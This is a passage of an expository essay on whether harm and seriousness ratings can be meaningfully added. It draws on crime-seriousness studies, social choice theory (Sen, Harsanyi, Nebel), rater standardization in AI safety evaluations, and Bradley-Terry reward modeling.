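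A defender of addition could reply that people compress large numbers. Perhaps they think twenty deaths are twenty times as serious as one but are reluctant to give a number that high. Researchers have found such compression in many magnitude estimation experiments. If so, a doubled score represents a twentyfold increase in seriousness. Converting the other scores by the same rule makes a $10,000 theft about 3,000 times as serious as a $10 theft, and a killing as serious as about half a million $10 thefts. Those figures are arguably more believable than the original ones.

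However, the conversion fails for kidnapping. In the original scores, kidnapping rates 21.2 on its own and 24.5 with a $1,000 ransom, which is less than the 28.1 total for a kidnapping and a separate $1,000 theft. After conversion, the ransom nearly doubles the seriousness of the kidnapping, while a separate $1,000 theft would add less than 1%. A milder conversion could make the scores for kidnapping and theft sum to the score for kidnapping with a ransom, but it would not work for the deaths. A ransom may be worse than a theft of the same amount, in which case kidnapping with a ransom would be another whole that differs from the sum of its parts.

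The Bureau of Justice Statistics also reports experiments to check that the scores didn't just reflect how people habitually use numbers. Forty students judged 30 crimes twice, once with numbers and once by drawing lines whose lengths matched the seriousness. If both methods record the same ratios, a graph of one against the other on logarithmic axes should have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.6, and became 0.98 only after the researchers adjusted the line lengths to bring it close to the expected value. In one of three smaller follow-up experiments, the slope was close to 1 without an adjustment. Such agreement would show that people are consistent across two ways of responding, but not that either response is proportional to seriousness, since people could compress both in the same way.

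### Tests of addition

Sellin and Wolfgang never asked anyone to judge a complicated event as a whole, so they could not tell whether its score matched the sum of its parts. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, Wagner and Pease (1978) asked 222 people how serious two offenses of the same type were compared with one. 18% said twice as serious, about 75% said less than twice, and 7% said more. In an earlier study of 286 people, 32% had said twice, 48% less, and 20% more. Wagner and Pease concluded that the seriousness of offenses is not additive.

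Wolfgang and his co-authors objected that these studies sorted answers into three categories instead of estimating how far the scores departed from addition. The objection is weak because if three quarters of people think two burglaries are less than twice as serious as one, adding burglary scores misrepresents their view, whatever the exact shortfall.

A better objection is that in extensive measurement, "twice as serious as a burglary" means "as serious as two burglaries", so nobody could consistently deny that two burglaries are twice as serious as one. The people who did deny it must have meant something else by "twice", so the ratios people report in magnitude estimation differ from the ratios that concatenation would define. Magnitude estimates therefore can't be meaningfully added, but this doesn't rule out some other additive scale of seriousness. To rule that out, researchers would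 need to find violations of the axioms of extensive measurement, such as two offenses whose order of seriousness reverses when the same third offense is added to both.

Wellford and Wiatrowski (1975) asked 118 students at Florida State University to judge complicated events directly, and compared the results with sums of scores for the events' elements. The correlation was 0.97. This is weak support for addition, because the correlation would be just as high if students judged every complicated event to be exactly half as serious as the sum of its parts. The two scores for individual events also differed widely. Relative to the mildest event, one scored 16.3 when students judged it whole and 37.3 when the researchers added up its elements.

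Gottfredson, Young and Laufer (1980) looked for the pattern behind such discrepancies. They asked 159 students at Johns Hopkins University to rate several crimes on an 11-point scale, and varied the amount of money lost from $5 to $10,000. For each crime they fitted a curve of the form

rating = k × (loss in dollars)^m,

where a larger m means that money matters more. The value of m was 0.113 for simple theft, 0.047 for robbery and 0.005 for rape with theft. The fitted curves imply that raising the loss from $10 to $10,000 increases the rating of a theft from about 3.4 to 7.4, but the rating of a robbery only from about 5.7 to 7.9. The same loss therefore adds about half as much to a robbery as to a theft. For rape, it adds almost nothing.

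The scale's upper limit could produce some of this. The fitted ratings for rape start at nearly 10 out of 11, so the money could add little. Robbery is well below the top, so the limit is a less plausible explanation there. But recoding the ratings might also remove this interaction, like the interaction between damage and intention in the earlier example of the neighbor's car. Between $10 and $10,000, some increasing recoding would make robbery exceed theft by the same amount at every loss. The students' ratings are therefore good evidence against adding the numbers they wrote down, but weaker evidence about seriousness itself.

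Gottfredson (1981), in *Describing Probation Populations*, considers these scores "certainly not additive". He speculates that the confrontation in a robbery overrides the loss of money. When he applied the fitted curves to scores from a new survey, in which people had rated crimes without being told the amounts involved, the result implied that a check fraud of about $150 was worse than a rape.

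Gottfredson rejected this ranking and blamed the starting points of the curves. He argued that when people read only that someone writes bad checks, they imagine a typical loss and include it in their rating, so adding an explicit loss counts the money twice. He worked backward to estimate the losses people had assumed: about $150 for a theft, $125 for a burglary, $50 for a street robbery and $850 to $900 for a series of check frauds. With these corrections the crimes fell into a sensible order, and he noted that the estimates were close to real average losses.

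The explanation is plausible, though he looked for it only because the first answer was absurd. He would probably have missed a less obvious error of the same kind. Anyone who adds ratings of separate features faces this problem. If raters scoring "a chatbot leaks a customer's records" already imagine some financial damage, a team that adds a separate score for financial damage will count part of that damage twice.

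### How large the errors are

The Bureau of Justice Statistics also tested simple addition and found that it fails. The amount of money stolen matters less when the accompanying crime is more serious. The researchers nevertheless argued that the errors are probably minimal in practice. The table compares the scores people gave to a crime and a theft judged together against the sums of the separate scores. The joint scores are smoothed by a fitted curve.

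| Crime combined with theft | $100, judged as a whole | $100, sum of parts | $10,000, judged as a whole | $10,000, sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 5.7 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Breaking and entering | 4.7 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| Injury requiring a hospital stay | 15.5 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| Kidnapping | 23.4 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 32.9 |

For a loss of $100, the sums are close to the judgments. For a loss of $10,000, they are too high for the more serious crimes (by 7.3 points for kidnapping) and too low for minor injury. But large losses are rare. In records of offenses by young people born in Philadelphia in 1958, 98% of simple thefts involved less than $1,000, and 0.1% involved more than $10,000.

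This is a fair defense of adding a small theft to another crime, but it succeeds largely because the theft adds so little to the total that an error in it hardly shows. The table has no row for two serious injuries or two deaths, where both parts are large. The closest case is the bombing with twenty deaths, for which the sum would be several times too high. This test therefore gives little support to an index that adds up many grave harms.

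### Sentences as weights

Most official crime indices now weight offenses by punishment rather than by public ratings. Statistics Canada's Crime Severity Index weights each type of offense by the share of convicted offenders who go to prison for it and the average length of their sentences. Britain's Office for National Statistics has published a severity score for England and Wales, also based on sentences. In academic work, Sherman and colleagues base their measure of harm on the starting points in sentencing guidelines. In each case, the analyst multiplies the number of offenses of each type by its weight and adds the results.

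Days in prison have a true zero and can be added, so the weights are on a ratio scale of punishment. An offense that carries 200 days is punished twice as heavily as one that carries 100. We could infer that it is twice as harmful only if courts set sentences in proportion to harm, but they also consider factors such as intention and previous convictions.

Los, Ignatans and Pease, in *First Generation Immigrant Judgements of Offence Seriousness*, consider weighting by guidelines better than plain counts, but object that guidelines are remote from what victims experience. They prefer victims' own ratings, and used those the Crime Survey for England and Wales collected for more than 55,000 incidents on a scale from 1 to 20. For a series of similar crimes against the same victim, probably by the same offender, the survey recorded a rating only for the most recent one, so they counted the series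 as a single event. This was cautious, since earlier incidents might have been more or less serious, but it means the data cannot show how the harm of repeated crimes accumulates.

Victims' ratings are closer to the harm, but their zero point is arbitrary. In the data of Los and colleagues, victims gave an average rating of 6.97 to crimes they reported to the police and 4.34 to crimes they didn't. Five average unreported crimes add up to more than three average reported ones (21.70 against 20.91), but to less if the survey numbers its categories from 0 to 19 instead of 1 to 20 (16.70 against 17.91). Sentence weights do not have this problem, which may be part of their appeal to statisticians.

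Courts do not simply add sentences. In England and Wales, a judge who sentences someone for several offenses must follow the principle of totality, which says the overall sentence should be just and proportionate to the offending as a whole. Sentences often run at the same time, so a burglar who would get two years for each of three burglaries might serve four years instead of six. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared sentences for single and multiple offenses in 2021. Such comparisons can measure the discount, but they don't by themselves show whether it reflects a belief that three burglaries do less than three times the harm of one.

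Punishments can fail to add up for reasons unrelated to the harm done. A sentence takes up part of one person's life, and a long one can destroy any prospect of returning to a normal life. A judge may also see three burglaries in one week as the result of a single bad decision. Neither reason makes the third household's loss smaller. If three different burglars had each robbed one house, the households would have suffered the same harm, but the sentences would have totaled six years, two more than the single burglar received. At least this part of the discount must therefore concern the offender.

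A judge might refuse to give a prolific shoplifter a murderer's sentence because she thinks no number of small thefts is as harmful as a murder. That judgment about harm would contradict the Archimedean axiom. But the length of the sentence does not show whether her reason concerned harm or punishment. A researcher could separate the two by asking people to compare the harm of bundles of crimes in which every crime has a different offender, without mentioning punishment.

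## Adding ratings across people

A harm index usually covers many victims and draws on many raters, so it also combines numbers from different people. There are two reasons to do this, and they have different requirements even though the arithmetic is nearly the same. A safety team might ask five raters how dangerous a chatbot's medical advice is, and average their answers as five estimates of one fact. Or it might ask five users how much a new refusal policy would help or hurt each of them, and add up the answers to see whether the policy does more good than harm.

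### Estimating one fact

Averaging estimates requires surprisingly little agreement about how to use the form. Suppose harm has an interval scale and a response has true harm v. Rater j writes down aⱼv + bⱼ plus some random error, where aⱼ is positive. A rater with a large a spreads ratings widely, and a rater with a large b rates everything high. If the same raters judge every response, the average rating of a response is

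āv + b̄ + average error,

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the raters' a and b. This rises with v, so apart from noise the averages put the responses in the right order, even if no two raters share a unit or a zero.

The argument fails if raters see different responses, as they often do in large projects. A response that happens to go to strict raters then looks worse than it is. Errors must also be independent. If none of the raters has medical training and all of them miss the same danger, averaging will not reveal it. Most importantly, the raters must be estimating the same fact. If a policy affects five users differently, their ratings measure different quantities, and an average should not remove their disagreement as if it were noise.

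### Gains and losses that fall on different people

Suppose Ann and Bob rate two chatbot policies from 1 to 7 for how good each would be for them.

| | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 |
| Bob | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

The permissive policy has the higher total because Ann rates it 3 points above the strict policy and Bob rates it only 2 points below. If Bob had used numbers 10 higher throughout, the permissive policy would still lead, 19 to 18. If he had used numbers twice as large, the strict policy would lead, 14 to 13.

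In general, let xᵢ and yᵢ be person i's ratings of options X and Y. If everyone has the same unit but a separate zero, an admissible recoding replaces each rating uᵢ by a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with a greater than 0. X's lead over Y becomes

Σ(a·xᵢ + bᵢ) − Σ(a·yᵢ + bᵢ) = a · Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ).

Each bᵢ appears once on each side and cancels, and a positive a cannot change the sign. If each person also has a separate unit aᵢ, the lead becomes

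Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ),

and nothing cancels. Whenever some people gain and others lose, one choice of units puts X ahead and another puts Y ahead. The total is safe from reversal only when everyone who cares prefers the same option, and then nobody needs a total.

Comparing sums of ratings therefore requires a common unit, but it doesn't require a common zero as long as the same people are on both sides of the comparison. If a policy would bring in new users, each new user's bᵢ appears on only one side and doesn't cancel.

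Two people's gains could be comparable even if their levels of well-being are not. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, gives the example of one person's preference for keeping a job and another's preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream. We can sensibly say that the first preference is stronger without having any view about which person is better off.

### Sen's framework

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule for combining people's rankings of the options uses only those rankings, always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options using only people's rankings of those two, it must make one person a dictator. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen asked what more information would make possible. In his framework, each person's well-being under each option is a number, and an assumption about measurement determines which recodings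 of the numbers are admissible. A rule is usable under that assumption if it ranks the options the same way after every admissible recoding.

The table combines results from Blackorby and Bossert's survey, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004), with the case of a common unit and separate zeros, which Nebel discusses. Dictatorship is allowed in every row, so the last column lists only rules that treat people alike.

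| What the numbers record | Admissible recodings | What we can compare between people | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | uᵢ → fᵢ(uᵢ), each fᵢ increasing | Nothing | None |
| A separate interval scale for each person | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing | None |
| Interval scales with a common unit | uᵢ → a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses | Total |
| One shared order | uᵢ → f(uᵢ), f increasing | Levels | Median, worst-off, leximin |
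| One shared interval scale | uᵢ → a·uᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses | Total, median, worst-off, leximin |
| One shared scale with a fixed unit | uᵢ → uᵢ + b | Levels and exact sizes of gains | The same four, and some sums that favor the worse off |
| One shared ratio scale | uᵢ → a·uᵢ | Levels, gains and ratios | The same four, and totals that give extra weight to levels below zero |

The worst-off rule ranks options by the well-being of whoever does worst. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the well-being of the next worst-off person, and so on. "None" means that no rule is both impartial and certain to prefer whatever is better for everyone.

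Sen found in 1970 that giving each person a separate interval scale adds nothing to that person's ranking of the options. This is because the framework compares two options at a time, and an interval scale preserves nothing about two numbers except their order. For example, if an increasing recoding turns a person's 2 and 5 into 1 and 100, multiplying by 33 and subtracting 65 does the same. Better measurement of each person separately therefore cannot replace comparisons between people.

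Medians don't always solve the problem of combining ordinal ratings, as the row for a shared order shows. Renumbering is sure to leave the same person at the median only if everyone's ratings are renumbered in the same way. If one rater's "4" means what another's "3" means, the person who gave the middle number may not hold the middle view.

When several rules are compatible with the scale, measurement theory doesn't determine which one to use. Blackorby and Bossert report that on a shared interval scale, for three or more people, four ethical conditions leave only leximin and rules that rank options by the total whenever the totals differ. The rule must treat people alike, favor a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, disregard people whom the choice does not affect, and not always favor inequality. Under leximin, the smallest gain to the worst-off person would justify any loss to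 the best-off. Someone who finds that absurd has an ethical reason to prefer the total.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A common unit makes totals meaningful, but it does not explain why anyone should rank options by them. The economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1955. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries over outcomes, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

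1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. These utilities are the numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive from choices among lotteries.

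Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In a second lottery, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them. By premise 3, the lotteries are also equally good overall.

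Let V be the overall value of an outcome, listing Ann's fruit first, and let two coconuts have the value 0. By premise 2, a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, so

½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides gives

V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).

Bob always has a coconut in the first term on the right, so that term depends only on Ann's fruit. By premise 3, it is proportional to her utility. The other term is proportional to Bob's utility. The value of the outcome is therefore a weighted sum of the two utilities.

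A critic who values equality can object to the step from "equally good for each" to "equally good overall", because Ann and Bob always have the same luck in the first lottery, while one of them always does better than the other in the second. Greaves acknowledges that this is a principled reason to reject premise 3.

The theorem also does not provide a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can choose units that make all the weights equal to 1, because each person's unit of utility is arbitrary. But this only builds the weights into the units, and the premises still allow Ann's interests to count ten times as much as Bob's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum.

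### Whether lottery-based utility measures well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem is about the wrong quantity. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi added up numbers that describe rankings of lotteries. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of his or her well-being. One outcome gives two people well-being of 16 and 0, and another gives them 5 each. The first has more total well-being (16 against 10) but less total utility (4 against about 4.47), so with equal weights it ranks as worse under Harsanyi's theorem. Someone who accepted all three premises could then reject utilitarianism and give priority to the worse off.

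In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse rightly pointed out. He argues that this feature still provides no compelling ethical reason to treat the utilities as more than ordinal.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes "well-being" already referred to one particular quantity, which it may not have done. She gives the example of a cubic package that is twice as big as another. Whether it needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which, although everyone agrees about which package is bigger. She suggests that "well-being" was similar before decision theory. People agreed about many cases of better and worse,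 but their use of the word didn't settle which of several quantities they meant. Harsanyi could then choose the lottery-based quantity to make the word precise, and prove something about it.

She defends this choice by arguing that the known alternatives are less suitable. One would count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and another would measure whatever brain activity underlies happiness. Both might not reflect how much a change matters to someone, whereas rankings of lotteries are already judgments about what is worth risking for what. She presents this part of the argument as preliminary.

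The reply defends Harsanyi well but gives little support for adding ordinary ratings. Given the three premises, the overall ranking follows the weighted sum of lottery-based utilities, whatever we call them, so a team that had collected such utilities could ignore the dispute. Most teams have only Likert-style ratings. The theorem supports adding these only if they are a linear function of each person's lottery-based utility, and even then the weights would have to come from outside the theorem.

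### A total without lotteries

Arrow asked about utilitarianism, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Nebel takes up the question in *Extensive measurement in social choice*. He assumes for the sake of argument that each person's well-being satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement, so that it adds up when outcomes are concatenated, for instance when one period of history follows another. He also requires the overall ranking of outcomes to satisfy those axioms.

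Without comparisons between people, the axioms again lead to dictatorship. They make overall value a weighted sum of people's well-being, but each person's well-being has its own unit. As with Ann and Bob, changing the units can reverse the order of two options whenever two people with positive weights disagree about them, so only one person can have a positive weight. Multiplying people's levels of well-being instead of adding them would avoid this problem, because changing a person's unit multiplies both options' products by the same factor. But this works only if everyone's well-being is positive.

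The result changes if we can say whether one person's life in one outcome is at least as good as another person's life in a different outcome. Ranking outcomes by total well-being is then the only impartial rule that meets Nebel's conditions. This result covers populations of different sizes because extensive measurement fixes the zero. Sen's framework, in which people share a unit but have separate zeros, does not cover them.

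The requirement on the overall ranking is a strong ethical assumption. If one outcome is better than another, it must stay better when the same third outcome is joined to both, regardless of how that affects inequality between people.

### Rules that use a fixed threshold or yardstick

Sen noticed in 1977 that his framework does not distinguish a change in people's well-being from a change in the unit used to measure it. If everyone's numbers double, everyone may have become twice as well off, or the unit may have become half as large. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark 2016) illustrates the problem by comparing an outcome that gives two people well-being of 40 and 70 with one that gives them 50 each. Someone might prefer the first for its higher total. If hardship then halved everyone's well-being, to 20 and 35 in the first outcome and 25 each in the second,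 the same person might prefer the equal outcome because it protects whoever is closest to disaster. This change of mind is reasonable, but the framework rules it out because it treats halving well-being the same as doubling the unit.

Morreau and Weymark solve the problem by attaching a description of its scale to each number. In "Ethics without numbers", Nebel solves it by removing the numbers. A rule then applies directly to how good each option is for each person, just as a claim about length can apply to rods without mentioning meters. Without numbers, doubling everyone's well-being is always a real change, and a rule may respond to it.

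Some rules that the table excludes become possible. One ranks options by how many people are above a fixed level of well-being and breaks ties with leximin. This rule needs only a shared order, since anyone who can rank lives can tell whether a life is above the level. Nebel compares it to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain point on the Mohs scale, a preference that makes sense even if the scale's steps are unequal. The level can also differ from person to person, in which case counting the people above their levels requires no comparison of well-being between people.

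Safety evaluations commonly report the share of raters who find a response unacceptable. A good defense of this practice is that each rater applies a personal threshold, and the count stays the same however raters number the categories. This doesn't show that the threshold is right, and someone still has to decide where "unacceptable" begins or leave that to the raters.

Nebel also describes a way to add gains without comparing people. We choose a reference gain for each person, divide that person's gain or loss by it, and add the results. Each person's units cancel, so Ann and Bob could each use any interval scale. But the choice of reference gains determines how much each person counts. Nebel admits that some rules of this kind are absurd, and compares the worst to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches. He concludes that measurement theory alone cannot rule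 them out, and that a rule with a special level or reference gain needs an ethical defense.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

Even when they judge the same things, some people mostly choose the ends of a rating scale and others stay near the middle. Analysts usually correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from each of that rater's scores and dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation. This is Nebel's method with the standard deviation as the reference gain, although analysts usually present it as a technical step.

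Standardizing assumes that the responses each rater saw were equally harmful on average and equally varied, and that all raters perceive harm alike. Any remaining difference in average or spread must then come from how they use the form. When these assumptions are false, the method erases real information:

- **Differences between batches.** One rater gets harmless responses and scores them 0, 0 and 1. Another gets dangerous ones and scores them 3, 3 and 4. After standardizing, both sets become −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so the mildly annoying response counts as much as the most dangerous one.
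- **Differences in level.** Two people rate the same three jokes about a religion. An outsider scores their harm 0, 1 and 2, and a member of the religion scores it 2, 3 and 4. The standardized scores are identical, even if the jokes really do hurt the member more.
- **Differences in strength.** A person who scores three options 3, 4 and 5 gets the same standardized scores as one who scores them 1, 4 and 7. If the second person has much more at stake, the sum no longer reflects it.

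With only two options, standardizing gives everyone who has a preference a score of 1 for one option and −1 for the other, so adding the scores amounts to counting votes. Ann and Bob's policies would tie. With more options, the result can depend on an option that nobody is considering. If Ann rates a third policy 3 and Bob rates it 1, the permissive policy beats the strict one on standardized scores. If Ann rates it 7 and Bob rates it 5, the strict policy wins, although neither has changed a rating of the other two. Bob's 1 widens the spread of his ratings, which shrinks the standardized difference between his ratings of the original two policies, and Ann's 7 does the same to hers.

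Standardizing each rater's scores is most reasonable when raters are estimating the same fact and see large, randomly assigned batches. Their averages and spreads should then be similar if they use the form in the same way. Standardizing is least reasonable for adding up people's gains and losses, because differences between people in level and strength are part of what the sum should measure.

Even for estimates, the correction may be too simple. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give each rater a separate zero, or a separate zero and unit, and notes that research on human judgment has found significant violations of such assumptions. A rater may be strict about mild cases and lenient about severe ones, which no single shift or stretch can correct. Alternatively, everyone could rate the same reference cases, or the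 instructions could describe in detail what earns each score. This may give raters a common scale, but only if they read the descriptions the same way.

### How groups of raters respond to severity

Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research studied whether higher scores from different groups correspond to more severe violations. Their main dataset contains AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. Expert raters followed written guidelines and marked each image safe or unsafe. Raters recruited from different demographic groups scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The researchers sorted these raters by gender, age group and ethnicity, and took the most common score within each group.

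They devised two measures. For monotonic precision area, they calculate the share of images at each score that the experts called unsafe. This share should rise with every step up the scale, so rises increase the measure and falls reduce it. Weighted recall area is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for two types of violation, with the experts' verdicts as the reference.

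| Group | Sexual: monotonic precision | Sexual: weighted recall | Violent: monotonic precision | Violent: weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| South-Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| East-Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

For sexual images, the groups separated unsafe from safe about equally well, but they differed more in whether each step up the scale meant greater severity. Across all images, Latinx and East-Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision. Among East-Asian raters, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently as the score went from 1 to 3. Standard measures of rank agreement mostly failed to reflect this because they closely follow weighted recall.

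The ranking of groups depended on the reference. When the researchers compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of the experts, groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that historically marginalized groups notice, and that the experts' guidelines may cover those harms. A low score therefore indicates disagreement with the chosen reference, not necessarily careless rating.

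A second dataset contained 107,620 online comments that people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. With the other raters as the reference, groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. The comments came from websites where young people are especially active, so the younger raters may simply have understood the slang better.

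Monotonic precision also partly measures how people use the form. A rater who gives 0 to every image the experts call safe and 4 to every image they call unsafe agrees with the experts perfectly and has a weighted recall of 1. But the formula gives higher scores to people who use the whole scale, so this rater's monotonic precision is only 1/6. Mishra and colleagues intend this, and they list unused categories as one possible cause of a low score. A gap in monotonic precision between two groups could therefore come from how they use the form, their views about harm, or both.

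However, renumbering the categories cannot explain the gaps, because both measures use only the categories' order. They stay the same under any increasing recoding, even a different one for each group, so standardizing each group's scores would leave every figure in the table unchanged. The groups partly disagree about which images are more severe, which is a worse problem than having separate units and zeros.

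Mishra and colleagues advise developers to inspect the images behind such disagreements before training a reward model, and warn against using low scores to exclude groups. The next step depends on why the developers are combining the ratings. If the scores are estimates of whether an image breaks a written rule, developers can reasonably give less weight to raters whose scores track violations poorly. If the scores record how much the image hurts the people who see it, giving a group less weight undercounts the harm to that group in the total.

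## Reward models: what comparisons reveal about differences

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with rating forms. A labeler who reads two chatbot responses and picks the better one does not have to decide what a 4 means, and labelers who would use a rating scale differently can still make the same choice. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback therefore usually collect choices between pairs of responses. But training requires a number for every response, so they fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number called the reward. They train the chatbot to give responses with higher rewards. The labelers only reported which response was better, so it is not obvious what a difference between two rewards measures.

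### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

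Write p for the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. Then p/(1 − p) = exp(r₁ − r₂), and taking logarithms gives

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Labelers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the added number can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) represents this number as C(x), an arbitrary function of the prompt x. If a medical answer has a reward of 5 and a poem written for a different prompt has a reward of 2, the labelers' choices are no evidence that the medical answer is better.

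A network still assigns definite rewards to both, because it generalizes from one prompt to another. But if labelers compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't support comparing a poem with code, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. Labelers could instead compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in keeping to a single prompt. Such comparisons would relate the constants to one another, but the question would need careful wording. A labeler who prefers a fine poem to a mediocre medical answer may mean that the poem answers its prompt better, or that it matters more.

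### A unit made of noise

The unit of reward comes from the labelers' disagreements. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed value, and that each labeler perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a normal distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When the biases have scale b, the reward gap is the gap in value divided by b. Labelers whose biases vary twice as much therefore produce reward gaps half as large for the same responses.

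In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model with normally distributed noise. The table shows the gap that the same choices imply under each model.

| Share of labelers who prefer the better response | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The two columns differ in more than their unit of measurement, because the gap at 99% is 2.1 times the gap at 90% under Bradley–Terry but only 1.8 times under Thurstone. The choice of model can therefore change which of two differences is larger. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer response B to A, 90% prefer C to B, and 99% prefer E to D. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between A and C is 4.39, smaller than the 4.60 between D and E. Under Thurstone, the difference between A and C is 2.56, larger than the 2.33 between D and E.

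Data could in principle show which model is right. If labelers compare A with C directly, Bradley–Terry predicts that 98.8% will prefer C, and Thurstone predicts 99.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take hundreds of comparisons of the same pair, and Sun and colleagues note that in typical training data each response appears in just one comparison. A public chatbot leaderboard, with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, is much better suited to this test. Other models are possible too, such as the more general one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which reduces to Bradley–Terry only under specific assumptions about how quality is distributed.

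If no Bradley–Terry rewards fit the labelers' choices exactly, the fitted gaps also depend on which pairs the labelers saw. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this in general. For example, suppose 90% of labelers prefer B to A, 90% prefer C to B, and 90% prefer C to A, whereas an exact fit would require 98.8% to prefer C to A. With these same preferences, the fitted gap between A and C is about 4.4 if nearly all the data compare A with B or B with C, but about 2.2 if nearly all the data compare A with C.

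The formula has the same form as the Rasch model and shares its paradox, because perfectly consistent labelers would reveal only an order. A network can still learn something about distances from their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices between items whose true values they knew. Even when the choices contained no noise, the correlation between true and fitted gaps averaged 0.53. The information presumably came from the fact that networks tend to fit smooth functions. This tendency suited the test, since the true values were themselves the output of a small network. Nobody knows whether the value of chatbot responses varies as smoothly.

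### Uses that need only order

How much this matters depends on how developers use the rewards. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Any increasing recoding of the rewards leaves the same response on top, so an ordinal scale for each prompt is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that reward models in general only need to rank responses correctly, since their purpose is to identify good ones. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a chatbot to imitate best-of-n sampling, using an objective that also stays the same under any increasing recoding.

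The usual method of training needs more than order. It raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty when the chatbot's behavior moves away from that of the starting model. If π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

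If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the trained chatbot give the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The responses are ranked the same way in both cases, so the difference in behavior comes from the size of the gap alone. The arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect these probabilities, because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The choice of unit doesn't affect them either if the developers adjust β to match, since doubling both r and β leaves r/β unchanged.

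These percentages match those in the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot gives the better response exactly as often as labelers would choose it. This goal is coherent, but it is odd when 12% of labelers overlook a dangerous mistake, because the chatbot would then make that mistake 12% of the time.

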